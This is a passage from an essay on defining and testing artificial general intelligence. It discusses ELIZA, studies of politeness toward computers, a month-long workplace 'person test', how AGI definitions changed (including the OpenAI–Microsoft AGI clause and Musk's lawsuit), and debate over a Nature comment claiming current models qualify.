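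Lists also favor tasks whose answers are easy to check, because benchmarks need such answers. Developers find it easiest to train models on the same kind of task, so these lists will tend to make machines look more capable than they are. A month of ordinary dealings includes plenty of requests with no set answer, such as how to tell an actor tactfully that he is too loud.

This defence assumes that people can tell when their dealings have succeeded. The history of chatbots gives some reason to doubt it.

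### ELIZA

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compared his chatbot to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" but wants to seem interested, so he asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" ELIZA found a keyword, split the sentence around it, changed "you" to "I" where necessary, and fitted the other words into a ready-made reply. If it found no keyword, it made an empty remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

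ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because patients accept a therapist who seems to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient, as does any knowledge or insight she credits the therapist with.

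In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) described how his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his remark that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users still felt close to ELIZA even when he explained that it understood nothing. In a 1976 book, he concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". People now call this tendency to read too much understanding into a computer's words the ELIZA effect.

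The stories are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. The secretary knew she was typing to a machine, and may only have wanted privacy, as people do when writing a diary. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reports that researchers still don't know her name. They also found several versions of ELIZA's most famous conversation, and think Weizenbaum probably assembled the published one from more than one exchange.

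### Politeness to computers

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford tested responses to computers more carefully. *Are people polite to computers?* (1999) starts from the familiar fact that people give kinder and more uniform answers when someone asks about their own performance than when a third party asks about it. Nass and his co-authors had 30 people do a task with a text-based computer and then evaluate its performance. Some answered on the same computer, some on another of the same type, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably, and their ratings varied less. The groups were small, but a second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, gave the same result.

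In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) studied 48 participants using computers that behaved either dominantly or submissively. They found that a few cues were enough to give a computer a personality, and that people responded to it as they would to a person with a similar personality.

A person can be polite to a machine without judging it to be intelligent. In a later review, Nass and Moon argue that the participants did not believe the computers had minds, so anthropomorphism cannot explain the results. They describe politeness towards computers as an overlearned social habit. In another study they review, people thought that a "specialist" television set showed better programmes than a "generalist" one, though presumably few of them believed that the set itself had any expertise.

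What people believe about a machine does affect how they treat it. In the experiment that *Media Inequality* describes, a computer gave every participant scripted replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person in the next room. Those participants showed many more of the behaviours that build a relationship than the ones who knew it was a program. The Stanford findings may also have dated, since Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, disputes that people still treat such machines as if they were human. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".)

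None of these experiments used modern chatbots, which give far more convincing replies, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. Superficial cues evidently still mislead people who are trying not to be fooled. In the Finnish imitation games, slang misled most of the judges who relied on it.

The experiments suggest that the person test can be biased for or against the machine. If the assistant asks the theatre's organiser how it is doing, she will probably answer more kindly than she would on paper. But because she knows it is a machine, she may chat less with it than with the newcomer, who then learns more about what she wants. She can guard against the first bias by recording her verdicts where the assistant can't see them, and partly offset the second by giving both assistants the same written briefing.

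### Scoring outcomes

A better safeguard is to count outcomes instead of impressions. The theatre log records whether somebody unlocked the side door, regardless of how understanding the assistant sounded.

ELIZA would have failed the test on the first morning. Weizenbaum observed that users supply much of its apparent understanding, but that they won't defend the illusion "against all odds". Its replies got worse very quickly once the user stopped playing the part of a patient. Almost every reply in the famous conversation responded only to the sentence just before it, so any continuity came from the reader. A program like that can't use on day 15 what it heard on day 2, and if the organiser told it to book a van, it might ask her a question about vans instead of booking one.

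Weizenbaum wrote a version of ELIZA that could reveal misunderstandings instead of hiding them. In one example, a user typed in formulas for the areas of circles and spheres and asked for the area of a ball. The program asked whether a ball was a circle, and then whether it was a sphere. Later the user mentioned that a globe was a sphere, and the program calculated the globe's area without asking anything. Within this small subject, the program could ask relevant questions and use what the user told it. Weizenbaum suggested that we feel understood when someone asks us relevant questions and finally solves our problem. The organiser's log records much the same evidence.

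Outcomes aren't enough to judge everything an assistant does. When the organiser asks for help with a note to a volunteer whose father has died, the note matters for how it makes him feel, and the only evidence of that may be somebody's impression. An outcome can also depend more on the user than on the assistant, so the organiser has to record her own help. But most explanations, corrections, tasks and promises have results that a stranger can check, such as a correctly spelled name or a van at the door.

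### The gaming problem

A machine might build up a good record in a way that requires little intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment at Daily Nous, compares the problem to buying fruit. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that a fruit grew on a plant. If she learns that many people have long worked on making convincing imitations, and that this shop may stock them, a glance is no longer enough. Maudlin thinks it is equally reasonable, and not a bias, to take into account that engineers built a system to produce human-like answers.

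The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a related difficulty, mainly about feelings, which they call the gaming problem. If an injured animal guards its wound, that is some evidence of pain, and the animal can't have learned to do it by reading about pain. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who feel pain, so it can produce the verbal signs of pain whether or not it feels any.

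Intelligence is harder to fake than pain. A system can say "I understand" without understanding, just as it can say "ouch" without being hurt. But a system that applies an explanation correctly to a new case has exercised the ability to use explanations, not just shown a sign of it. The main danger is that it used a less general method than the organiser supposes, perhaps because its training covered thousands of theatres, and that it will fail as soon as something unusual happens. The organiser can check for this by trying it on unfamiliar requests in several workplaces.

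The gaming problem also affects what it means for evidence to count equally. Suppose that a successful month is 20 times as likely if an assistant is generally intelligent as if it isn't. An observer who begins 99% sure about the human newcomer ends up about 99.95% sure. If she begins only 10% sure about the machine, her odds are 1 to 9, and the same month changes them to

20 × 1/9 = 20/9, or a probability of about 69%

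A second month in a very different workplace would raise her confidence to about 98%, if it provided equally strong, independent evidence. But suppose the makers had trained the machine on many simulated months of theatre work, so that success was only twice as likely with general intelligence as without it. One month would then bring her confidence to only 18%. (All these numbers are invented.) The evidence should count equally only in the sense that she applies the same rule to the person and the machine. She reached different conclusions because she knew different things about them.

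Maudlin goes further and denies that performance alone could ever justify calling a machine intelligent. He thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being impossibly large, as Block's machine would have to be. But they can't prove this, because whether they are unintelligent is the question in dispute.

Turing noticed that people readily generalise from the machines they know. They have seen thousands, each built for a limited purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and they conclude that every machine is like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Details of how a particular model was trained are much better evidence than such generalisations, and they also help an examiner choose requests that the training is unlikely to have covered.

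### Role play

Murray Shanahan, whose 2015 definition of AGI emphasised learning, suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. One of his examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object and then answers questions about it. A language model can answer the questions without having picked an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

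If a promise is only a line that the character speaks, the organiser may wonder whether anything will keep it on day 12. That worry is reasonable for a bare model. But if an agent's harness stores the promise and the agent then acts on it, the agent has done what she relied on it to do.

An actor who plays a surgeon on television only has to look like one. But if he operated on real patients for years and they recovered at the usual rate, he would have to know surgery. Similarly, a system can't act like a competent assistant for years on real tasks unless it is competent, though it could act sad for just as long without being sad.

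Role play does give a reason to worry about stability, because a model that plays a careful assistant for one user might play a careless one for somebody who writes to it differently. A serious trial would therefore use several organisers with different manners, including one who is rude and one who tries to talk the assistant out of what it has agreed to.

### What failing shows

Even if every system that passes the test is generally intelligent, a generally intelligent system could still fail it. For example, a brilliant prisoner who distrusts his guards may fail because he chooses to ignore their explanations and break all his promises to them, even though he is able to cooperate.

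The intelligent creature with a foreign way of life might fail the test because of us. It could pass with an interpreter, but interpreting needs some common ground. Weizenbaum thought that people understand one another partly because they share basic experiences, such as being born of mothers, and that even people from the same culture have trouble understanding one another when their lives have been very different. Turing similarly remarked that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream would matter mostly because it made friendship between people and the machine harder. If the creature had no custom like promising, and nobody found a way to explain ours, it would break agreements it didn't know it had made, though its own neighbours might rely on it every day.

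The woman who cannot form new memories would do well when the organiser asked her questions or changed the subject, but without her diary she would forget most corrections and promises. Because the person test gives its results by degree, it would rate her as less generally intelligent than she was before her injury. Most people would say that the injury damaged her memory but left her intelligence intact. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models with patients who have similar memory disorders, and does not think that such deficits rule out general intelligence.

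The organiser can often tell which kind of failure she is seeing by changing one condition at a time. If a machine misspells a name a week after she corrected it, she can run that part again with the correction in its notes. If it now gets the name right, the problem was memory. If it can't apply an explanation that is still in front of it, the cause isn't memory, and the failure counts much more heavily against its intelligence.

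### Intelligence and moral status

Passing the test also doesn't settle what people owe the machine. A newborn baby or a dog would fail nearly every dealing in the log, but it is wrong to hurt either of them for no reason. The shopping robot without feelings would pass easily. Concluding that a machine has moral claims because it passes requires a further premise, perhaps that anything able to make and keep promises has such claims, or that anything so good at dealing with people must have feelings. Many philosophers would dispute that promising is enough. The inference to feelings faces the gaming problem, because a model can learn words of joy or distress from human writing.

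In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that show the outward signs of consciousness so convincingly that people will believe they are conscious and campaign for their rights. He saw no evidence that such systems would really be conscious. He wanted companies to build AI that helps people without presenting itself as a person.

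Researchers who take AI welfare seriously, such as the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, argue that there is a realistic possibility of conscious AI in the near future, and that companies should prepare for it and look for better evidence instead of assuming an answer. They don't claim that a convincing performance proves consciousness either. One can share Suleyman's concern about users who are fooled by a chatbot and still think that AI consciousness deserves research. If the outward signs are unreliable, they are a poor reason to believe that a machine has feelings, but discounting them doesn't show that it has none. Training a model never to mention feelings would remove the signs without showing whether it has any.

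The practical reading of the person test doesn't depend on who is right about whether machines have feelings. A machine could pass while telling everyone who asked that it had no feelings, or that nobody knew whether it had any. If a machine did suffer, its suffering would matter just as much whether or not it had passed the test.

### The person test beside capability lists

| | Capability list | Person test |
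|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | The abilities its authors chose | Whatever comes up in the trial |
| **Repeatability** | High if the questions stay the same | Low for single dealings, better for averages |
| **Agreement between judges** | Very high with an answer key, lower without one | Depends on criteria written in advance |
| **Resistance to gaming** | Weak once developers know the categories | Better against prepared answers, worse against charm |
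| **Cost** | Mostly writing the tasks and testing people once | Weeks of people's time for every system |

The person test puts a machine in situations that nobody writing a list of abilities would think of, but it checks abilities haphazardly. A month's work at the theatre may never require algebra or map reading, so a machine could do well there and still lack abilities that a list would have checked. Testing it in several workplaces would fill some of the gaps, though nobody could say exactly which ones remained.

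Examiners can give this year's model the same questions as last year's, but the person test is harder to repeat. The caretaker's flu happens only once, and if the organiser stages it again for the next machine, she already knows what a good response looks like. Success rates can be compared across trials, but only roughly. The invented machine succeeded in 81 of 120 dealings, or about 68%. If that were its true rate and the dealings were independent, chance alone could easily produce a rate anywhere from 59% to 76% in another month.

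Two people marking algebra with an answer key will hardly ever disagree, but the two observers in the theatre trial disagreed about 15 of 120 dealings. Lists of abilities lose some of this advantage in consistency when they include abilities that are harder to mark, as Hendrycks and colleagues' list does.

If a test lists its categories in advance, such as mazes, developers can train a model for those categories. Training for the person test would mean practising every kind of ordinary work, and a model that then did better in workplaces it had never encountered would have learned something general. But developers could also train a model to be charming, so that users forgave a broken promise after a warm apology. The log protects against this only if the organiser records what happened rather than how she felt about it.

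The person test's greatest weakness is the time it takes. If ten organisers each worked with a newcomer for 20 days, the newcomers alone would put in 200 working days. A list also needs human participants for a fair comparison with people, but their results can be reused for many models. With the person test, the organisers would have to spend another month with every new machine, and its maker might replace it before they finished.

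Person tests are expensive, but a few could still show how far to trust the cheaper lists. Researchers could test several machines with known scores and see whether those that scored best on memory and reasoning also remember corrections and keep promises at work. If a machine scored highest on the list but organisers still couldn't rely on it, its scores would not mean what the same scores mean for a person.

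## Why the definitions changed

Definitions of AGI have changed a lot since 2007, partly because tests turned out not to measure what people thought they measured. Researchers and companies also changed the definitions because robots were hard to build, because machines came close enough to meeting them for old ambiguities to matter, and because a great deal of money depended on the wording.

### The wording from 2007 to 2026

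Jasmine Sun traces the term's early history in *agi (disambiguation)*. In the 2007 book, Goertzel loosely described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve new ones they knew nothing about at the start. In 2011, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about the risks of advanced AI, called AGI "the emerging term of art" for "real" AI.

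OpenAI's charter moved the emphasis to paid work in 2018. A system no longer had to understand itself, and arguably didn't have to learn anything after its makers had finished it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, lists another of the company's definitions in *The term AGI is almost useless*: "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A brilliant adviser that waited for instructions at every step might meet that definition, but it would not be "highly autonomous", as the charter requires.

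Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, became less definite about AGI over time. In a 2024 interview that Scientific American quotes, he said he no longer thought of it as "like a moment in time", and that he and the interviewer would probably disagree about the month or even the year it arrived. By 2025 he described it as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". Sun finds this definition particularly weak, and it does require less than the charter's. The system has to match humans instead of outperforming them, in "many fields" instead of most valuable work, and it doesn't have to be autonomous. "Increasingly complex" also describes a trend, so it doesn't set a level for a system to reach.

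Researchers were meanwhile moving towards finer measurements. DeepMind's levels of 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues' scores of 2025 and DeepMind's profiles of 2026 all show how close a system is to AGI, as well as whether it has reached it. All three compare machines with people, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula of 2007 measures task complexity in a chosen programming language, or reference machine. According to Sun, Legg said on a 2023 podcast that he had moved towards human-level comparisons because a human is the most natural reference machine for judging how complex a task is. The human standard is less universal, but researchers can measure it by testing people.

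Some company leaders avoided the term or declined to define it. Dario Amodei found "AGI" too religious and too much like science fiction, so he writes about "powerful AI" instead. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was pursuing AGI, said in January 2024 that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it.

Some people began to speak of "superintelligence", Bostrom's word for machines that greatly exceed human performance in virtually every field of interest. Many people now use "AGI" to mean the same thing. The pioneers of AGI expected machines to surpass people eventually, but they treated this as a stage after AGI. Musser recalls in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the early *Terminator* films, a thinking machine starts working on an exact date. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" today either mean superintelligence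 or are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

Generality and level of intelligence are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models could attempt almost any subject, though they could barely write a sensible paragraph.

By 2026, the meaning of "AGI" had therefore shifted in two directions. Altman's wording lowered the requirements, while popular use raised them beyond what any human can do.

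### Chess, exams and the Turing test

A friend of the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard thinks most people from 1995 would call today's AI humanlike, and perhaps superhuman. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Béchard connects this with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people want humans to stay special. When a machine does something they thought only humans could do, Hofstadter argues, they call the task merely mechanical and redefine "real intelligence" to exclude it.

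Researchers call this pattern the AI effect. Many people treated skill at chess as a sign of thinking, but gave it much less weight after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened to a lot of less famous work. The programming language Lisp and proof-checking programs came out of attempts to understand or imitate thought, but programmers soon regarded them as ordinary tools.

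But people also had a better reason to stop using chess as a marker. Deep Blue could only play chess, so people learned from its victory that a machine can play superb chess without general intelligence. They would have had to admit their mistake even if they had no wish to keep humans special.

The Turing test lost some of its standing in a similar way. Béchard writes that GPT-4.5's success in 2025 barely made the news, although it would have astonished people in the 1990s. But ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o in the same experiment, so it was reasonable to be less impressed by the test.

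Hofstadter's explanation is more convincing where the new standard would exclude nearly every human. Béchard jokes that an AGI now has to do doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market, "because, of course, that's what it means to be human". Suleyman's million-dollar test and the bet between Marcus and Brundage actually include requirements of this kind. Someone who accepts that her neighbour is generally intelligent but requires a machine to win a Nobel Prize is judging the two by different standards.

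Altman's later wording is easier to satisfy than the charter's, so the AI effect cannot explain it. Musser notes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans to keep them apart, whereas the leading companies now try to remove it. These companies gain from announcing that they have built an AGI, or are about to, so they have less reason to make the definition stricter.

### The missing body

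The machine in Gubrud's 1997 definition had to be able to run a mine or fly an aeroplane. Nilsson's 2005 sample jobs included cleaning houses and helping a roofer. Amodei's "powerful AI" and Ng's 2026 test require only what a person can do through a computer.

Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would continue to have trouble handling objects. The definitions came to cover cognitive tasks, and later whatever a human could do while sitting at a computer with an internet connection. Moravec's paradox, first described in 1988, is that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Computers could do complicated mathematics long before most robots could fold laundry or turn a doorknob.

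This explanation fits the definitions based on work, but the timing fits less well. Researchers had known about the paradox for 17 years when Nilsson included the roofer's helper, and for 24 when Adams and colleagues published the coffee test. If difficulty alone had been enough to make researchers drop physical tasks from their definitions, they should have done so sooner.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably explains more of the timing. The most impressive systems now worked with text, and all of them would have failed a test item on roofing. Researchers who wanted to compare these systems had good reason to focus on tasks that only some of them could do.

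Some definitions never required a body. Pennachin and Goertzel described AGI as a software program, and Legg and Hutter's formula applies to agents without bodies. Turing separated physical from intellectual ability in 1950, before robotics had fallen short of anyone's expectations. These writers considered a body irrelevant to intelligence, regardless of how hard one was to build.

Nor has everybody dropped it. The stricter question on Metaculus still requires a system to assemble a model car.

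### Closer to the target

Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas that looks like a single point from a distance. In the early 2000s, programs could recognise postcodes or filter spam, but they were so far from every definition of AGI that it made no practical difference which one a speaker had in mind. Today's best systems are inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others'.

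When human-level AI was still far off, people didn't need to define it very precisely, as Bostrom's older writing shows. He treated human-level machines mainly as a stage on the way to superintelligence, from which he expected the greatest risks. His argument hardly depended on whether that stage began when machines matched the average worker or the best scientist.

Toner's explanation depends on uneven progress as well as distance. If machines had progressed as she says people once imagined, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, they might have met most of the definitions at roughly the same time. Real systems are jagged, so they can satisfy one definition years before another. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was still at least a decade away.

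The record supports this explanation better than any other for the years since 2022. Morris and colleagues published their levels within a year of ChatGPT's release and used them to grade it. Before then, there were no general systems to classify as "Emerging" or "Competent" AGI. A profile of scores is also more informative than a yes or no when a system is much better at some tasks than others.

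Some researchers wanted a precise definition even when AGI was still far off. Legg and Hutter published an exact formula for intelligence in 2007 because they wanted a theory of it. At the time, no machine was close enough to AGI for people to argue about whether it qualified.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a precise definition for a different reason. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. After Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026).

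The charter's definition was too vague for a contract. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, and their lawyers could have argued for years about what "most economically valuable work" covers. Sun reports that many people suspected that the clause encouraged OpenAI to declare AGI sooner.

In December 2024, The Information reported details of a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

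The $100 billion figure reflected what OpenAI might owe its investors and had nothing to do with how minds work. If OpenAI had promised them twice as much, AGI would have required $200 billion, even with the same machines. The figure made sense as a commercial safeguard because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay the investors in full. But it left room for dispute, since someone would have to judge whether a system could make the money before it had done so.

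Microsoft (2025) announced new terms for its partnership with OpenAI in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The verdict would also matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. But other terms still depended on the verdict, such as Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build an AGI before any declaration, it would have to stay within limits on computing power, which were well above the size of the training systems of the time.

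Béchard asked how the experts would decide. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the two companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for establishing it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced another agreement. The table compares its terms with the previous ones.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft's licence for models and products** | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
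| **Exclusive rights for Microsoft** | Until AGI | None; the licence is non-exclusive |
| **Selling OpenAI's products through other clouds** | Mostly restricted for developers' access to models until AGI | Allowed for all products |
| **OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft** | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| **Microsoft's licence for research methods** | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

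The April announcement never mentions AGI. It says that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are almost certainly right about the payments, but the announcement doesn't say what happened to the licence for research methods, which had also depended on the panel.

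After almost seven years, the companies dealt with the difficulty of defining AGI mainly by tying contract terms to calendar dates, such as 2032, which can be checked without a panel of experts.

Money clearly explains the contract. It may also explain why a company would welcome a looser public definition, since "human level, in many fields" is easier to announce than the charter's standard. Sun mentions that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor joke that AI companies are "pivoting from creating gods to building products", and that other critics think companies are weakening their definitions to hide slowing progress. The critics' suspicion is much less plausible now, because the best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

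Commercial interest explains the academic definitions much less well. Chollet has argued for a definition based on efficient learning since 2019, and a company that wanted to claim it had achieved AGI would hardly have chosen a test that its own models kept failing.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, put $38 million into it in its first years. He later accused Altman and a senior colleague of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. In an earlier suit, which he filed in 2024 and then withdrew, he had asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI. Such a ruling would have put the model outside Microsoft's licence, so a court might have had to decide what "AGI" meant.

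The case that went to trial in Oakland in 2026 was about other matters. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), Musk sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also claimed that Microsoft had aided and abetted OpenAI in breaching its charitable trust.

The trial lasted three weeks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. Because the claims were dismissed as late, the court did not decide whether GPT-4 or any other model is an AGI.

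### Whether the goalposts moved

Some people think that engineers have already built what "AGI" meant in 2010, and that the industry then changed the meaning. They say a machine only had to be general in the ordinary sense, able to play chess, talk about the game and move on to philosophy. Language models could do this by about 2021. In this view, companies have since used "AGI" for what people once called "seed AI", a program that can improve itself, and "superintelligence" for something even further off.

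Critics of this view replied in late 2025 that there had been no shared, testable definition to abandon. According to the 2007 book itself, researchers don't all mean the same thing by "general intelligence", and the term is not fully well defined. Legg and Hutter offered a formula that nobody can compute. Nilsson's early standard was the clearest. It required a system that can learn to do any of the thousands of jobs people do, and the critics said no language model had met it.

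The critics are right that there was no single standard for AGI, but individuals could still have changed their own. Someone who expected in 2010 that a machine able to discuss any subject would be an AGI, and who now insists that it must also run a business, has changed her standard even if her colleagues never shared it.

It is therefore more useful to track what each person has said over time than how the word is used. Agüera y Arcas said in 2023 that language models were general and still says so. Goertzel told Musser in September 2026 that OpenAI's newest model helped him work faster but lacked a creative spark. His 2007 wording does not mention creativity, so this sounds like a new condition, although he might reasonably count creativity as part of solving new kinds of problem.

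A person can also have a good reason to change her standard. Suppose a town gave driving licences to everyone who passed a written exam, because in practice all of them could drive. Then somebody who couldn't drive passed by memorising the handbook. The town could fairly add a road test, provided that ordinary drivers could pass it. Many early ideas of AGI similarly assumed that a machine with a few impressive abilities would have the rest, as a person usually does. Jagged systems don't fit that assumption, so examiners can fairly ask for more evidence, as long as they don't ask for something that ordinary adults can't do either.

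### Whether to keep the term

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily M. Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of fringe movements around them. They cite the $100 billion threshold as an example. They think the vague term inspires awe and helps executives avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money.

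Hanna and Bender's evidence includes claims that AGI will solve existing problems. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said people should not worry about AI systems' emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also think that promises of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure, and the House of Representatives' vote for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. They advise anyone who hears such a promise to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also criticizes people who warn that AI could destroy humanity, arguing that they and the enthusiasts both support the idea of AI with supreme abilities.

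The Microsoft clause fits this account well, but other definitions fit it badly. DeepMind's own researchers put no general system above "Emerging" in 2023, and ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI after it scored 99.9%. An interested party can also be right. A drug company profits from saying its drug works, but we have to look at the trial to find out whether it does.

Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Agüera y Arcas accepts that models train on that task but considers it special because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Users can then ask the model for almost anything, so one cannot tell from the training method alone whether the model is narrow.

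Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that a company's declaration that it has built AGI, by whatever definition, is "not an actionable event" for businesses, developers or policymakers. There was one large exception when they wrote this in 2025, because a declaration by OpenAI could have cost Microsoft valuable rights. The agreement of April 2026 removed most of that exception. Their view seems sound for other businesses, because a firm deciding whether to buy a system needs to know if it can do the firm's work, whatever its maker calls it.

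Toner would replace the term with descriptions of whatever a speaker expects to change the world. She suggests four:

- fully automated AI research, which might make AI improve very quickly;
- AI as adaptable as humans, which might cause massive and permanent job losses;
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy or chips;
- AI that is conscious or has moral status for some other reason, which should change how people treat it.

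AI that can automate AI research and AI that can also learn a job such as running a hotel could arrive years apart and call for different preparations. A government worried about unemployment would watch for the second, and might get no warning from the first.

Toner accepts "superintelligence" as a convenient word for systems far beyond today's. She admits that it is also vague, but thinks it remains useful because existing AI is still far enough from it. Her argument implies that the word will stop being useful if machines get close.

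Some people who see these problems keep the term anyway. Sun considers an all-or-nothing view of AGI misleading, but expects to go on saying "building AGI" because it is good shorthand for the belief that people will soon build machines more intelligent than themselves. She thinks the term works better as a sign of shared ambition than as the name of a technical milestone. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, thinks the purpose of definitions is to pick out important concepts. He doesn't mind if someone calls Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI to draw attention to what it can do, though he thinks it clearly falls short of a definition based on jobs.

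Sun's use of the word is harmless enough. An engineer who says she works on AGI tells her listener roughly what sort of company employs her and what it hopes to build. But if she predicts AGI by 2030, the listener still has to ask what she expects to happen by then.

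## Whether today's systems are AGI under each definition

People who say AGI already exists often refer to different systems and use different definitions. The most careful argument for the claim appeared as a comment in *Nature* in February 2026.

### The *Nature* comment

The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing-test experiment) wrote the comment. They start from a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted by commenters at Daily Nous. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for UC San Diego, the four look for breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means performing well in them, so a system that could produce only one plausible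 sentence on any subject would not qualify.

The authors think people often demand more of machines than of each other. General intelligence can't require perfection or universality, since hardly anyone knows even their own speciality perfectly and no human can do every cognitive task. They also argue that a machine doesn't have to resemble the human brain, which is only one possible design for a mind.

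They reject other requirements by giving examples of intelligence without them. The physicist Stephen Hawking could hardly move, so intelligence doesn't require motor skills. An Oracle of Delphi that answered accurately but spoke only when asked would be intelligent without setting its own goals. And a chess master who took ten years to reach her level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. Chollet would reject the chess argument, because he defines intelligence as efficient learning.

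They sort their evidence into three tiers. The lowest, "Turing-test level", covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people make. The authors conclude that leading language models have reached the expert tier, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

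The comment is a good answer to anyone who denies that a machine is intelligent merely because it makes mistakes or has no body. It is less convincing when a system has several gaps at once. Hawking could hardly move, but he remembered last year's conversations and chose his own research. A mind might manage without any one of these features but not without all of them, just as a person can live without one kidney but not without both.

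The tiers also describe language models as a class. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test doesn't show that it could win an olympiad medal. We need evidence from every tier about a particular system before we can call it generally intelligent.

### Replies to the comment

Martin Peterson found the article convincing, and reminded other readers of Daily Nous that it was a comment, not a peer-reviewed paper. Most of the philosophers who replied there were more critical. Daniel Story objected that the article defines AGI by what humans can do, then calls it "an anthropocentric bias" to expect the human abilities that need a body. He wrote that an alien who talked to us by radio might be intelligent without having AGI in the article's sense. The authors could answer that controlling a hand isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows exceptions, though they would then need to explain which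 ones.

Will Conner thought they dealt with autonomy too quickly. He finds it plausible that a general intelligence must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. On this view, the Oracle isn't a general intelligence. Conner also thinks that critics who ask for a body usually care about feedback from the environment, not about bodies as such. An agent in a harness gets some feedback, for instance when its code fails and it tries something else, so this objection is stronger against a bare chatbot.

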